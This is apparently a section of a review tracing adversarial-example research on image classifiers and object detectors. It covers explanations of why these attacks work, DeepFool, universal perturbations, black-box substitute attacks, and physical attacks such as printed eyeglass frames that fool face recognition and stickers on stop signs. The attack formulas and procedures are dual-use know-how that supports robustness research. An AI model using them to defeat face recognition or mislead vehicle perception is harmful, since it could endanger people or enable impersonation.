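Their own explanation starts from the fact that real images occupy only a thin part of the space of possible images, like a sheet of paper in a room. A boundary that cuts straight through the sheet can be far from most images. If the boundary tilts until it is almost parallel to the sheet, it still divides the images in nearly the same way. But it lies close to all of them, so a small step off the sheet crosses it.

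Tanay and Griffin calculated how little such a tilt affects accuracy. Let $v$ be the variance of the data across the sheet, $v_\perp$ the variance along it, and $\alpha$ the angle by which the classifier's weight vector leans out of the sheet. For normally distributed data, the share of images whose label changes as the angle goes from $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_2$ is

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left[\arctan\left(\sqrt{v / v_\perp}\,\tan \alpha_2\right) - \arctan\left(\sqrt{v / v_\perp}\,\tan \alpha_1\right)\right]$$

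If $v$ is a millionth of $v_\perp$, increasing the angle from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the labels, but the distance from a typical image to the boundary shrinks to about a sixth of what it was.

Tanay and Griffin blamed the tilt on overfitting. The MNIST SVM's weight vector was about 4° from the line joining the average 3 and the average 7 with a strong penalty on large weights, and about 83° from it with a weak one. The weak penalty also raised test error and made the adversarial changes faint and noise-like, as they are for deep networks. Tanay and Griffin suspected that deep networks overfit in a similar way, but said they did not know how to prevent it. Even for the SVM, the penalty stopped helping after a standard rescaling of the pixels. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) later conjectured that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

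The objection is right that linear behaviour in many dimensions is not enough to make a classifier vulnerable. For a linear classifier, the smallest $L_\infty$ change that reaches the boundary is the size of the score divided by $\sum_i |w_i|$, so extra pixels make an attack easier only if they increase that sum faster than the score. But a tilted boundary can be flat, and an attack on it still works by adding up the effects of many small changes. The linear and tilting explanations are therefore compatible, since tilting is one reason the score may be small compared with $\sum_i |w_i|$.

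### How linear are networks really?

In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the linearity assumption directly, using a program that finds every linear piece of a ReLU network that a straight line passes through. The line from an image to its FGSM example crossed many pieces, typically more than a line in a random direction. The gradients along this line differed from the starting gradient by more than 250% on average. Networks trained to resist attack had up to five times fewer pieces, which is hard to reconcile with the view that networks are fragile because they are too linear.

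These measurements show that the first-order expansion is inaccurate, but FGSM can still succeed because it only requires the loss to rise enough over the whole step. Attacks that take many steps succeed more often, which *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) treats as evidence that ordinary classifiers are not entirely linear over such distances. The paper's attack still uses a linear approximation to choose which wrong label to target.

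The linear explanation has firmer support for networks with random weights. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) considered inputs of length $\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions. With high probability, the network's output and its gradient are both about 1 in size, and the gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than $\sqrt{d}$. One step of roughly constant length, only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the input's length, therefore flips the sign of the output. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) extended the result to deeper networks.

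Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, then obtained a similar result for two-layer and deeper networks without first proving them nearly linear. That result is for networks with random weights and may not hold after training. *Feature Averaging* (2024) proved that approximate linearity leads to adversarial examples in a trained network, but under a simplified model of the data. Other theories have since appeared, but Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, still describe the origins of adversarial examples as mysterious.

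### DeepFool: stepping to the nearest boundary

FGSM takes a step of fixed size, which may carry the image well past the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, looked for the smallest change that works. For a linear two-class classifier $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, the shortest route to the boundary is

$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w$$

and its length is $|f(x)| / \|w\|_2$. If the score is 1 and the weight vector has length 5, the boundary is 0.2 away. For a network, DeepFool replaces each score with its linear approximation at the current image. It then estimates the distance to the boundary with every other class $k$, where $c$ is the original label:

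$$\frac{|f_k(x) - f_c(x)|}{\|\nabla f_k(x) - \nabla f_c(x)\|_2}$$

The program steps to the nearest of these approximate boundaries, recomputes the gradients and repeats until the label changes. It then extends the total change by 2% to carry the image just across the boundary. DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps, but it is not guaranteed to find the smallest change.

On GoogLeNet, DeepFool's changes averaged 0.19% of the image's $L_2$ norm, compared with 4.7% for FGSM. This comparison favors DeepFool, because FGSM is designed for $L_\infty$ and used one $\varepsilon$ for the whole test set, large enough to fool the network on 90% of images. Measured in $L_\infty$ on four smaller networks, DeepFool's changes were between a third and just over half the size of FGSM's. The older L-BFGS attack came close to DeepFool's results but was much slower. On one CIFAR-10 network, L-BFGS needed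 changes of 2.4% and took more than 50 seconds per image, while DeepFool needed 2.3% and took 1.1 seconds.

### One pattern for most images

If the direction of a change matters most, the same change might work on many images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) used DeepFool to build patterns that each alter the labels of many images. Their program starts with a blank pattern and goes through a set of images. Whenever an image keeps its label with the pattern added, DeepFool finds the smallest extra change that alters the label, and the program adds this change to the pattern. If the pattern exceeds a size limit, the program brings it back within that limit. The program keeps going through the set until the pattern alters the labels of enough images.

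They used 10,000 training images to make each pattern and tested it on 50,000 others. No pixel value could change by more than 10 on the 0-to-255 scale, so the patterns were nearly invisible. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes, whether or not the original prediction was correct.

| Network used to make the pattern | Fooling rate on that network | Range on the five other networks |
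|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |

A pattern made from 500 images, fewer than one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, changed the labels GoogLeNet gave to more than 30% of images. Networks tended to give the altered images one of a few dominant labels. Retraining VGG-F on images with such patterns reduced the fooling rate of a newly made pattern to 76.2%, and further rounds of retraining did not reduce it further.

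To find out why one pattern works on so many images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected the directions of the smallest adversarial changes for many images. Most lay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the full space, whereas unrelated boundaries would have spread them evenly through it. On CaffeNet, a random change from a 100-dimensional subspace of this kind altered the labels of nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for an unrestricted random change of the same $L_2$ size and 85% for the universal pattern. In a linear two-class model, all the directions would lie on a single line. The networks were more complicated, but their boundaries near different images still had much in common.

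### Attacking a remote classifier through a substitute

Biggio and colleagues had already attacked a detector of malicious PDFs through a substitute model. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues attacked image classifiers hosted by three companies. They started with just 100 to 150 images and used only the labels the classifiers returned.

The attacker asks the target to label the starting images and trains a substitute network $F$ on the answers. Random noise makes poor additional training data, so the attacker creates new images by moving each existing one in the direction to which the substitute is most sensitive:

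$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x F_{O(x)}(x)\big)$$

Here $O(x)$ is the label the target gives $x$, $F_{O(x)}$ is the substitute's output for that label, and $\lambda$ is the step size, usually 0.1. The target labels the new images, the attacker retrains the substitute, and the cycle repeats. Each round doubles the collection, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. After the last round, the attacker runs FGSM on the substitute and submits the resulting images to the target.

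The first target was a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind that was about 95% accurate. A substitute whose training began with 150 MNIST images was only 81.2% accurate, but the target mislabelled 84.24% of the adversarial examples made with it at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. When training began instead with 100 digits that the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad, the substitute was 67% accurate and the target mislabelled 78.72%. Apparently, a substitute can be a poor classifier and still work if its gradients resemble the target's.

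A classifier hosted by Amazon misclassified 96.19% of adversarial examples made using logistic-regression substitutes trained with 800 queries, and one hosted by Google misclassified 88.94%. Both had misclassified about 8% of unaltered digits. Amazon's documentation indicated that its classifier was also a logistic regression, which probably helped the attack. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) also attacked classifiers hosted by the two companies, relying on transfer between different types of model as well as within one type.

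Papernot and colleagues attacked classifiers trained for their experiments, not products that the companies had built for the public. They had uploaded MNIST to each service, which trained a classifier automatically without showing them the method or the parameters. The changes were also large, at 30% of the range from black to white, although people could still read the digits. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) distinguishes the Google service in these experiments from Google Cloud Vision, a ready-made classifier that Google had trained on large amounts of its own data.

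## The first physical demonstrations: printed photographs and eyeglass frames, 2016

The image attacks described so far fed altered pixel values straight to the classifier. When the classifier gets its images from a camera, an attacker can change only the scene in front of the camera. A printer cannot reproduce every colour, a lens blurs fine detail, a sensor adds noise, and a phone compresses the picture before storing it. In 2016 it was an open question whether a perturbation of a few brightness levels would still mislead a classifier after these changes.

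Two groups of researchers tested physical attacks in 2016. One faintly changed every pixel of its photographs before printing them, and the other printed bold patterns on eyeglass frames.

### Attacks in many small steps

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked Inception v3, a Google network trained on ImageNet. They measured the perturbation budget in $L_\infty$ on the 0-to-255 scale, so $\varepsilon = 16$ lets each pixel value change by at most 16 levels. They used FGSM and two new attacks that take many smaller steps.

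The basic iterative method moves every value by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss for the correct label $y$, then recomputes the gradient and repeats:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{n+1} = \text{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x_n + \alpha \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_n, y)\big)\Big)$$

The clip function keeps each value within $\varepsilon$ of the original and within the range from 0 to 255. Kurakin and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 and took 20 steps when $\varepsilon$ was 16. A value reaches the limit after 16 steps if its slope keeps the same sign, but may end up close to where it began if the sign changes. Mądry and colleagues later made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard attack for testing defences. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes PGD as an elaboration of Kurakin and colleagues' method.

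Many ImageNet classes are breeds of dog, so an attack that merely avoids the right label may only turn one sled dog into another. The least-likely-class method aims for a more serious mistake. It picks the label $y_{LL}$ to which the network gives the lowest probability for the clean image, and moves down the loss for that label:

$$x_{n+1} = \text{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x_n - \alpha \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_n, y_{LL})\big)\Big)$$

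Both methods usually did more damage than FGSM when the network read the image files directly.

### Printing and photographing the images

For each attack and budget, Kurakin and colleagues printed 102 clean images beside their altered versions on an office printer. They photographed the pages by hand with a phone, without carefully controlling the lighting, angle or distance. A program then used QR codes printed in the corners of each page to find the images, crop them and warp each one back into a square. This removed most of the effect of viewing angle before the network classified the images.

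The table gives the network's accuracy at $\varepsilon = 16$ on randomly chosen images. The samples differed between attacks, so the accuracy on clean images also differs.

| Attack | Clean files | Altered files | Clean photographs | Altered photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.3% | 36.3% | 79.8% | 36.4% |
| Basic iterative | 81.4% | 28.4% | 72.9% | 49.0% |
| Least-likely class | 79.4% | 1.0% | 71.1% | 60.0% |

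Printing and photographing the images barely changed the overall success of FGSM. The least-likely-class attack was by far the strongest on digital files, but the classifier's accuracy on its images rose from 1.0% to 60.0% after they were printed and photographed with a phone.

Kurakin and colleagues wrote that an attacker using FGSM at this budget could expect the network to misclassify about two thirds of the photographs. That is correct, but the network also misclassified 20.2% of the clean photographs, so the attack raised the error rate by about 43 percentage points, to 63.6%. The least-likely-class method raised it by only 11 points.

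### The destruction rate

Accuracy alone does not show how many successful attacks the camera undid, since some images were wrong from the start. Kurakin and colleagues therefore defined the destruction rate. It considers only images that the network labels correctly when clean and incorrectly when altered, and gives the share of them that it labels correctly again after some transformation $T$, such as printing and photographing. If $c$ is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, the rate over images $x_k$ with altered versions $x'_k$ is

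$$d = \frac{\sum_k c(x_k)\,\big(1 - c(x'_k)\big)\,c\big(T(x'_k)\big)}{\sum_k c(x_k)\,\big(1 - c(x'_k)\big)}$$

Among the randomly chosen images, 12.5% of the FGSM examples were no longer misclassified after being photographed, compared with 40.4% of the basic iterative examples and 72.2% of the least-likely-class examples.

A real attacker could choose which images to print, so Kurakin and colleagues repeated the experiment using only images that the network labelled correctly when clean and incorrectly when altered, with a confidence of at least 0.8 both times. Because every image in this set counts towards the destruction rate, that rate equals the network's accuracy on photographs of the altered images. The rate was 5.1% for FGSM, so nearly 95% of the attacks still worked after printing and photographing. It was 60.0% for the basic iterative method and 87.5% for the least-likely-class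 method.

Choosing the most promising images thus helped the crude attack but hurt the iterative ones. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative methods reach very high confidence through subtle, interdependent changes that a camera easily disrupts. If so, selecting for confidence would select the most fragile examples. The filter may also have worked against the attacker because it favoured images that the network recognised easily when clean. Once the camera had weakened the perturbation, the network would readily classify such an image correctly again.

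### Why the cruder attack survived

FGSM moves almost every pixel value by the full $\varepsilon$ in a direction that raises the loss over a wide range of step sizes, so the change keeps much of its effect even when part of it is lost. The iterative methods repeatedly adjust the direction to fit the exact image, which makes their changes more effective on that image but also more dependent on it.

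In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), the same three researchers found a related pattern when they tested examples made for one network on another. Attacks with many steps transferred somewhat less well than attacks with one. In both cases, the more closely an attack fits one network's response to one exact image, the less well it works when the network or the image changes.

To find which parts of the process destroyed adversarial examples, Kurakin and colleagues applied artificial changes to 1,000 images. Altering the brightness or contrast destroyed less than 5% of the FGSM and basic iterative examples, and less than 20% of the least-likely-class ones. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression destroyed more, as many as 80–90% for the iterative methods. None of the changes destroyed every adversarial example. The difference between the types of change fits the idea that much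 of the iterative attacks' effect depends on fine detail, which blur and compression remove but a change in brightness mostly preserves.

Kurakin and colleagues also showed several printed images to a phone app that ran a different classifier from the one they had attacked. The app recognised a clean picture of a washing machine but mislabelled altered versions. The test showed that a physical attack could work without access to the target model, but a few examples are not enough to estimate a success rate.

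How well faint changes survive printing also depends on the classifier. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained six models to detect whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot, then altered 500 blank bubbles so that the models would classify them as filled. With a budget of 16/255, all six models misclassified every altered image file. After the bubbles were printed on a laser printer and scanned, two models classified all of them correctly, and the other four classified 96.2%, 84.4%, 13.6% and 0% correctly.

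A laser printer prints grey as patterns of black dots, which makes the scanned bubbles darker and noisier than the originals. Mahmood and colleagues passed the scans through a separate noise-removing network, but their attacks did not account for the dots or this network. The models that resisted might therefore do worse against an attacker who accounted for them. A model's weakness on digital images poorly predicted its weakness on paper. One of the two models most fragile on digital images still read 96.2% of the printed bubbles correctly.

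### Printed eyeglass frames

Kurakin and colleagues could print the entire input, but a person in front of a camera cannot control every pixel of their image. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, therefore confined the perturbation to a pair of eyeglass frames. The frames covered about 6.5% of a 224 × 224-pixel face image, and the attack could change their colours as much as necessary.

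Sharif and colleagues attacked face-recognition networks to which they had full access. They started with a published network that recognised 2,622 celebrities and retrained its final layers to make one network that recognised 10 people and another that recognised 143. Both groups included the three researchers who would wear the frames. The two networks were about 97% accurate on ordinary test images.

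They studied an untargeted attack, which they called dodging, and a targeted one, which they called impersonation.

For impersonation, a program looked for the pattern $r$ that minimised

$$\sum_{x \in X} \text{loss}(x + r,\, t) + \kappa_1 \, TV(r) + \kappa_2 \, NPS(r)$$

Here $t$ is the person to impersonate and $X$ is a set of photographs of the wearer. A pattern tuned to a single photograph might fail when the wearer moved, so the first term adds up the loss over every photograph in $X$. Because real glasses slip, the program also shifted the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees during the search. For dodging, the program instead raised the loss for the wearer's own name.

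The second term is the total variation, which measures how sharply neighbouring pixels differ:

$$TV(r) = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{(r_{i,j} - r_{i+1,j})^2 + (r_{i,j} - r_{i,j+1})^2}$$

A camera is unlikely to capture abrupt differences between adjacent pixels accurately, so a smooth pattern reaches the network with less distortion. Smooth patches of colour also look more natural.

The third term, the non-printability score, penalises colours that the printer cannot produce. For a pixel colour $\hat{p}$ and a set $P$ of printable colours, it is

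$$NPS(\hat{p}) = \prod_{p \in P} |\hat{p} - p|$$

and the score of the pattern is the sum over its pixels. The product is zero if $\hat{p}$ matches any printable colour, since one of its factors is then zero. To find $P$, Sharif and colleagues printed a palette covering a fifth of the possible colours, photographed it, and reduced the result to 30 representative colours. Printers also distort the colours they can produce. The researchers therefore recorded what came out for each colour they requested, and requested whichever one would come out closest to what they wanted.

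Printing one pair of frames cost about $0.22. The wearers glued the printed fronts to real glasses.

### How often the frames worked

Sharif and colleagues took 30 to 50 photographs of each wearer for each attack, in a room without outside windows. The wearers stood at a fixed distance, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads only slightly. The last column of the table counts an impersonation only if the network's confidence exceeded a threshold that an operator might set, 0.85 for the smaller network and 0.90 for the larger.

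| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Person impersonated | Impersonation | With threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | Bauer | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| 10 people | Bhagavatula | 97.2% | Sharif | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| 10 people | Sharif | 80.0% | Clive Owen | 16.1% | 0% |
| 143 people | Bauer | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | Bhagavatula | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.2% | 0% |
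| 143 people | Sharif | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

Dodging worked reliably, but success at impersonation depended on who was impersonating whom. Sharif's ordinary-sized frames never fooled the smaller network, so the figures in his row for that network come from larger frames that covered 10% of the image. He was the only person in that network's training data who wore glasses. The researchers suspected that the network had learned to associate glasses with him, which would make him hard to disguise with another pair.

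Sharif and colleagues also attacked Face++, a commercial service that returned only the three most likely names and their scores. They tried four impersonations, three times each. All 12 attempts succeeded, and the average number of queries per impersonation ranged from 25 to 134. These attacks altered image files, and nobody wore the resulting frames.

The 2016 test was small, with three wearers in one room, and the same group later ran a harder one. In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018), Sharif and colleagues compared the 2016 method with a new one that used a neural network to design the eyeglass frames. Three wearers turned their heads up and down, left and right, and in a circle in front of four face-recognition networks. On average, the 2016 method succeeded at dodging in 67% of video frames and the new method in 97%. For impersonation, the averages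 were 31% and 70%.

The 67% average combines very different results for the three wearers. The old method worked in 82–100% of frames for two of them. For the third, again Sharif, it failed completely against three of the networks and worked 36% of the time against the fourth.

The follow-up also tested whether the frames were as inconspicuous as the researchers had hoped. In this test, 301 people judged whether frame designs were real or generated by an algorithm. They judged 61% of the real designs to be real, but only 31% of the patterns from the 2016 method and 34% of those made for printing. An observer might well find the frames odd, but would not necessarily recognise them as an attack.

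Sharif and colleagues' physical tests supported the concern with printable colours. They fitted a statistical model to the results and found that going from the lowest non-printability score to the highest cut the odds of success to about a third. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera report in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) that later researchers often kept the score but replaced the measured colours with a generic set. They also attribute a fixed palette to the 2016 work, although Sharif and colleagues took theirs from their own printer.

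Shrestha and colleagues designed decals for the roofs of vehicles seen from the air, limiting some to colours measured from their printer and others to an evenly spaced set. In simulation, the measured colours made the attack stronger against some models and weaker against others. When they photographed printed decals, they detected no effect, but their test could only rule out success rates above 13.3%, so it could not rule out the 12.1% predicted in simulation. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) notes that glasses and stickers remain sensitive to variations in how a camera captures the image, and that many users would struggle to make good enough copies.

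### Faint everywhere, or strong in one place

The printed photographs carried small changes across the whole image, while the eyeglass frames made large changes to a small part of it. On a 224 × 224 colour image, moving every value by 16/255 gives an $L_\infty$ size of 0.063 and an $L_2$ size of about 24. If an attacker instead recolours only the 6.5% of pixels in the frames, moving each value by half the range from black to white, the $L_\infty$ size is 0.5, eight times as large, and the $L_2$ size is about 49. Anyone can see the frames, so the attack relies on people accepting them as ordinary glasses.

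Sharif and colleagues had first tried altering whole faces digitally, and every attempt succeeded with an average change of 1.7 per pixel. They thought such changes would fail in practice, because printing and scanning introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel. But a larger error does not necessarily cancel the attack, because random errors affect a network's output much less than an attacker's aligned changes do. This helps explain how Kurakin's faint FGSM patterns could survive printing. A stronger reason to expect failure is that nobody can apply a precise, faint pattern to a living face.

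An attack confined to a small area needs to make large changes there. In the 2018 digital tests, a PGD attack that could change each value in the frames by at most 0.12 on the 0-to-1 scale achieved dodging in 37–85% of attempts, depending on the network, and impersonation in at most 13%. Increasing the limit to 0.47 and allowing more steps raised dodging to 100% and impersonation to 78–100%.

A defence against one kind of change may not work against the other. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, simulated the eyeglass attack on networks built to withstand small $L_p$ changes. Networks trained on faint adversarial examples fell below 40% accuracy under strong attacks. Those that relied on randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image, fell below 20% even under fairly weak attacks. The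 same networks were much more accurate under the faint changes they were designed for, so Wu and colleagues attributed the poor results to the mismatch between the two kinds of attack.

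## Objects, patches and road signs: the dispute over changing viewpoints, 2017–2018

In the physical attacks of 2016, the camera hardly moved. Kurakin's program straightened every photograph before the network classified it, and the people wearing Sharif's eyeglass frames stood at a fixed distance. As a car approaches a road sign, the sign grows in the camera's picture and the viewing angle changes from frame to frame. In July 2017, four researchers at the University of Illinois argued that this movement would defeat physical attacks.

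### Driving up to a stop sign

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) attacked YOLO, an object detector, which is a network that finds and labels the objects in a picture. They photographed stop signs from a car, cropped the signs out of 100 photographs, and altered them with FGSM, Kurakin's basic iterative method and L-BFGS. They used unusually large perturbations, up to 51 of the 255 brightness levels for FGSM, to show that even strong attacks would fail. They then printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. The table gives the share of printed signs that YOLO detected.

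| Printed sign | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| FGSM | 57% | 29% |
| Basic iterative | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |

At half a metre, the two stronger attacks roughly halved YOLO's detection rate. At 1.5 metres, none of the attacks reduced it by more than one percentage point, although YOLO also missed most of the unaltered signs at that distance.

In a smaller test with 30 signs, however, an attack worked better from further away. Lu and colleagues made FGSM patterns against a road-sign classifier and showed the printed results to YOLO. The detection rate fell from 67% to 47% at half a metre, and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres. They thought this was because these patterns were coarser, so distance seems to have destroyed only fine patterns.

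For a more realistic test, Lu and colleagues fixed poster-sized prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen, running YOLO on two frames per second. YOLO mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and detected it correctly in the others. It detected the remaining altered signs about as well as unaltered prints. Lu and colleagues argued that a car could take a running majority vote over the frames, so an attack that worked only at one distance would do little harm.

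Their conclusion was milder than their title. They wrote that "we might not need to worry about it in many real circumstances", and asked whether anyone could construct an example that works under most viewing conditions. Their own three attacks were not designed to do this, since each optimised its pattern for a single fixed image.

### Averaging over many views

Athalye (2017) replied within a week in *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post on OpenAI's website. He agreed that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. Enlarging one altered picture of a cat by just 0.2% made the network classify it as "tabby cat" again instead of "desktop computer". But he also showed altered pictures that kept their wrong label when he resized, rotated and shifted them.

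Athalye and Sutskever (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called the method expectation over transformation, or EOT. It looks for an altered image $x'$ that maximises the average log probability of a target label $y'$ over a whole distribution $T$ of transformations $t$, such as rotations, changes of size and changes of brightness:

$$\max_{x'} \ \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y' \mid t(x'))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

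Nobody can compute this average exactly, because there are too many possible transformations. But the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a small random sample gives a usable estimate. At each step, the program draws a new random sample of transformations, averages their gradients and moves the image in that direction. Over many steps, changes that help at one size and hurt at another tend to cancel out, while changes that help at most sizes accumulate.

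Athalye and Sutskever compared EOT with two simpler methods by trying to get an image of a cat classified as "oil filter" at every zoom level from 1 to 5. Ordinary PGD worked only at zoom level 1. An attack optimised for five fixed levels worked at those five but failed in between. Only EOT, which sampled zoom levels at random, worked reliably across the range.

In the final version of the paper, Athalye and three new co-authors extended the method to solid objects. The attacker controls the colours of an object's surface, not the image itself, so the program renders a computer model from random viewpoints and adjusts the surface colours to mislead the network from all of them. The simulation covered every rotation, brightness from half to double, and random colour errors to allow for 3D printers' poor colour reproduction. Sharif's group had measured their printer's colours, whereas Athalye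 and colleagues looked for a pattern that would work despite the errors.

The labsix researchers printed a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso, and photographed each 100 times from many angles. Inception v3 labelled the turtle a rifle in 82% of the photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16%, and recognised a turtle in 2%. For the baseball, the figures were 59%, 31% and 10%. Many of the other wrong labels were close to the target, such as "revolver" and "holster" for the turtle. The group's announcement, *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), went further than these counts by stating that the turtle was classified as a "rifle" at every viewpoint.

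The turtle was stronger evidence against the objection about angles than against the one about distance. In the simulation, the longest camera distance was only 1.2 times the shortest, whereas the distance between a car and a sign may shrink tenfold while the sign is in view. The method also does not guarantee that an attack will work under conditions outside the chosen distribution, and it can fail if that distribution is too wide or the perturbation budget too small.

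### Patches that nobody tries to hide

Athalye and colleagues still kept the altered object close to the original. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped this requirement. Their attack covers part of the scene with a brightly coloured sticker, whose pixels may take any value. They used EOT to find a patch $p$ that makes the target label likely in any picture:

$$\max_{p} \ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\, t \sim T,\, l \sim L}\big[\log P(y' \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big]$$

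Here $A$ rotates or resizes the patch according to $t$ and pastes it into the image $x$ at location $l$. Because the average also runs over many images, the attacker does not need to know what else will be in the scene. In their demonstration, the network VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. After they placed a printed patch beside the banana, the network labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

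Brown and colleagues also optimised a patch on four ImageNet networks and tested it on a fifth. The patch worked far better than pasting in a picture of a real toaster, but it had to cover much more of the image than an attack tailored to one known picture and network. A phone app that ran an unknown classifier mistook the printed patch for a toaster only when the patch filled a large part of the view. Brown and colleagues had not restricted the patch to printable colours, which may have weakened the printed version. *PatchCleanser* (2021), a later defence, credits them with introducing the patch attack and mentions LaVAN, a concurrent attack on digital images.

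Brown and colleagues argued that an attacker may not need to hide the change, because many systems run without anyone checking the images, and a passer-by might take the patch for art. In their explanation, patches work because an ImageNet classifier must give one label to a picture that may contain several things. It learns to report the most prominent one, and the patch is more prominent than any real object. A detector labels each object separately, so they expected it to report a toaster where the patch was and still find everything else. *DPatch* (2018) soon extended the patch attack to detectors.

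### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, altered real, full-sized road signs. They looked for a perturbation $\delta$ that minimises

$$\lambda\,\|M \cdot \delta\|_p + NPS(M \cdot \delta) + \mathbb{E}_{x_i \sim X^V}\, J\big(f(x_i + T_i(M \cdot \delta)),\, y^*\big)$$

The mask $M$ is 1 where the attacker may change the sign and 0 elsewhere. It keeps the perturbation off the background, which the attacker can't control, and can restrict it to shapes that look like graffiti. The first term keeps the perturbation small, and the second is Sharif's non-printability score. The third is the loss for the target label $y^*$, averaged over a set of pictures $X^V$ that includes real photographs of the sign at different distances, angles and light levels. The function $T_i$ turns and resizes the perturbation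 to match the sign in each picture.

The method of Eykholt and colleagues differs from EOT mainly in using real photographs, because they thought simulated transformations could miss subtle physical effects. Athalye and colleagues replied that taking and preparing many photographs for every example is laborious, and that it is unclear how to extend the approach to solid objects.

Eykholt and colleagues built two classifiers, one trained on US signs and the other on German signs with US stop signs added. For the stationary tests, they photographed each altered sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. For the drive-by tests, they filmed from a car approaching from about 250 feet away at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame. The table shows how often the classifier gave the attacker's intended label.

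| Change to the sign | Classifier | Target label | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over a stop sign | US | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti-style stickers | US | Speed Limit 45 | 66.7% | not tested |
| Black and white stickers | US | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | German | Speed Limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |
| Poster over a right-turn sign | US | Stop | 73.3% | not tested |

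The classifier for US signs labelled the unaltered stop sign correctly in every frame of the drive-by test. A majority vote over the frames would still have led both classifiers to mislabel signs with the black and white stickers. But some of the decisions were close. From 5 feet away at an angle of 45°, the classifier for US signs gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 0.37 and "Stop" 0.31.

The researchers had also cropped every picture by hand so that the sign filled the frame as it did in the pictures used to design the attack. When they cropped less carefully, the black and white stickers produced the target label in 70% of cases on one classifier and 60% on the other, and a wrong label of any kind in 90% and 100%, respectively.

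### Finding a sign before reading it

The dispute came to centre on the cropping. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the road-sign group's own pictures and videos. Both detectors found every altered stop sign in the published pictures and detected those in the videos about as well as genuine signs.

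Lu and colleagues argued that an attack on a road-sign classifier poses no particular threat by itself, because cars don't receive cropped pictures of signs and a detector has to find the sign first. Faster R-CNN proposes regions that might contain an object and then classifies each one. The second version of YOLO divides the picture into 361 cells and predicts five boxes for each, 1,805 in total. For each box, it gives a confidence that the box contains an object and a probability for each of 80 kinds of object. To hide a stop sign, an attacker must push its score below the detection threshold in all of these boxes.

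They gave several reasons why fooling a detector should be harder than fooling a road-sign classifier. The classifier's signs are cropped tightly and resized to a standard size, which removes most of the effect of distance. A detector's boxes rarely fit an object exactly, so the pattern appears in a different place within the box each time. Detectors also use an object's surroundings. The road-sign classifiers also worked on images of 32 × 32 pixels, where an attacker may need to change fewer pixels to confuse the network.

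These were good reasons to expect difficulty, but the experiment tested only whether stickers that Eykholt and colleagues had designed for two small classifiers would transfer to detectors. Nobody had yet optimised a physical attack to fool a detector from many viewpoints. Lu and colleagues accepted that detectors might not be immune, and claimed only that there was no evidence yet of a physical example that fooled one.

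### Detectors fail too

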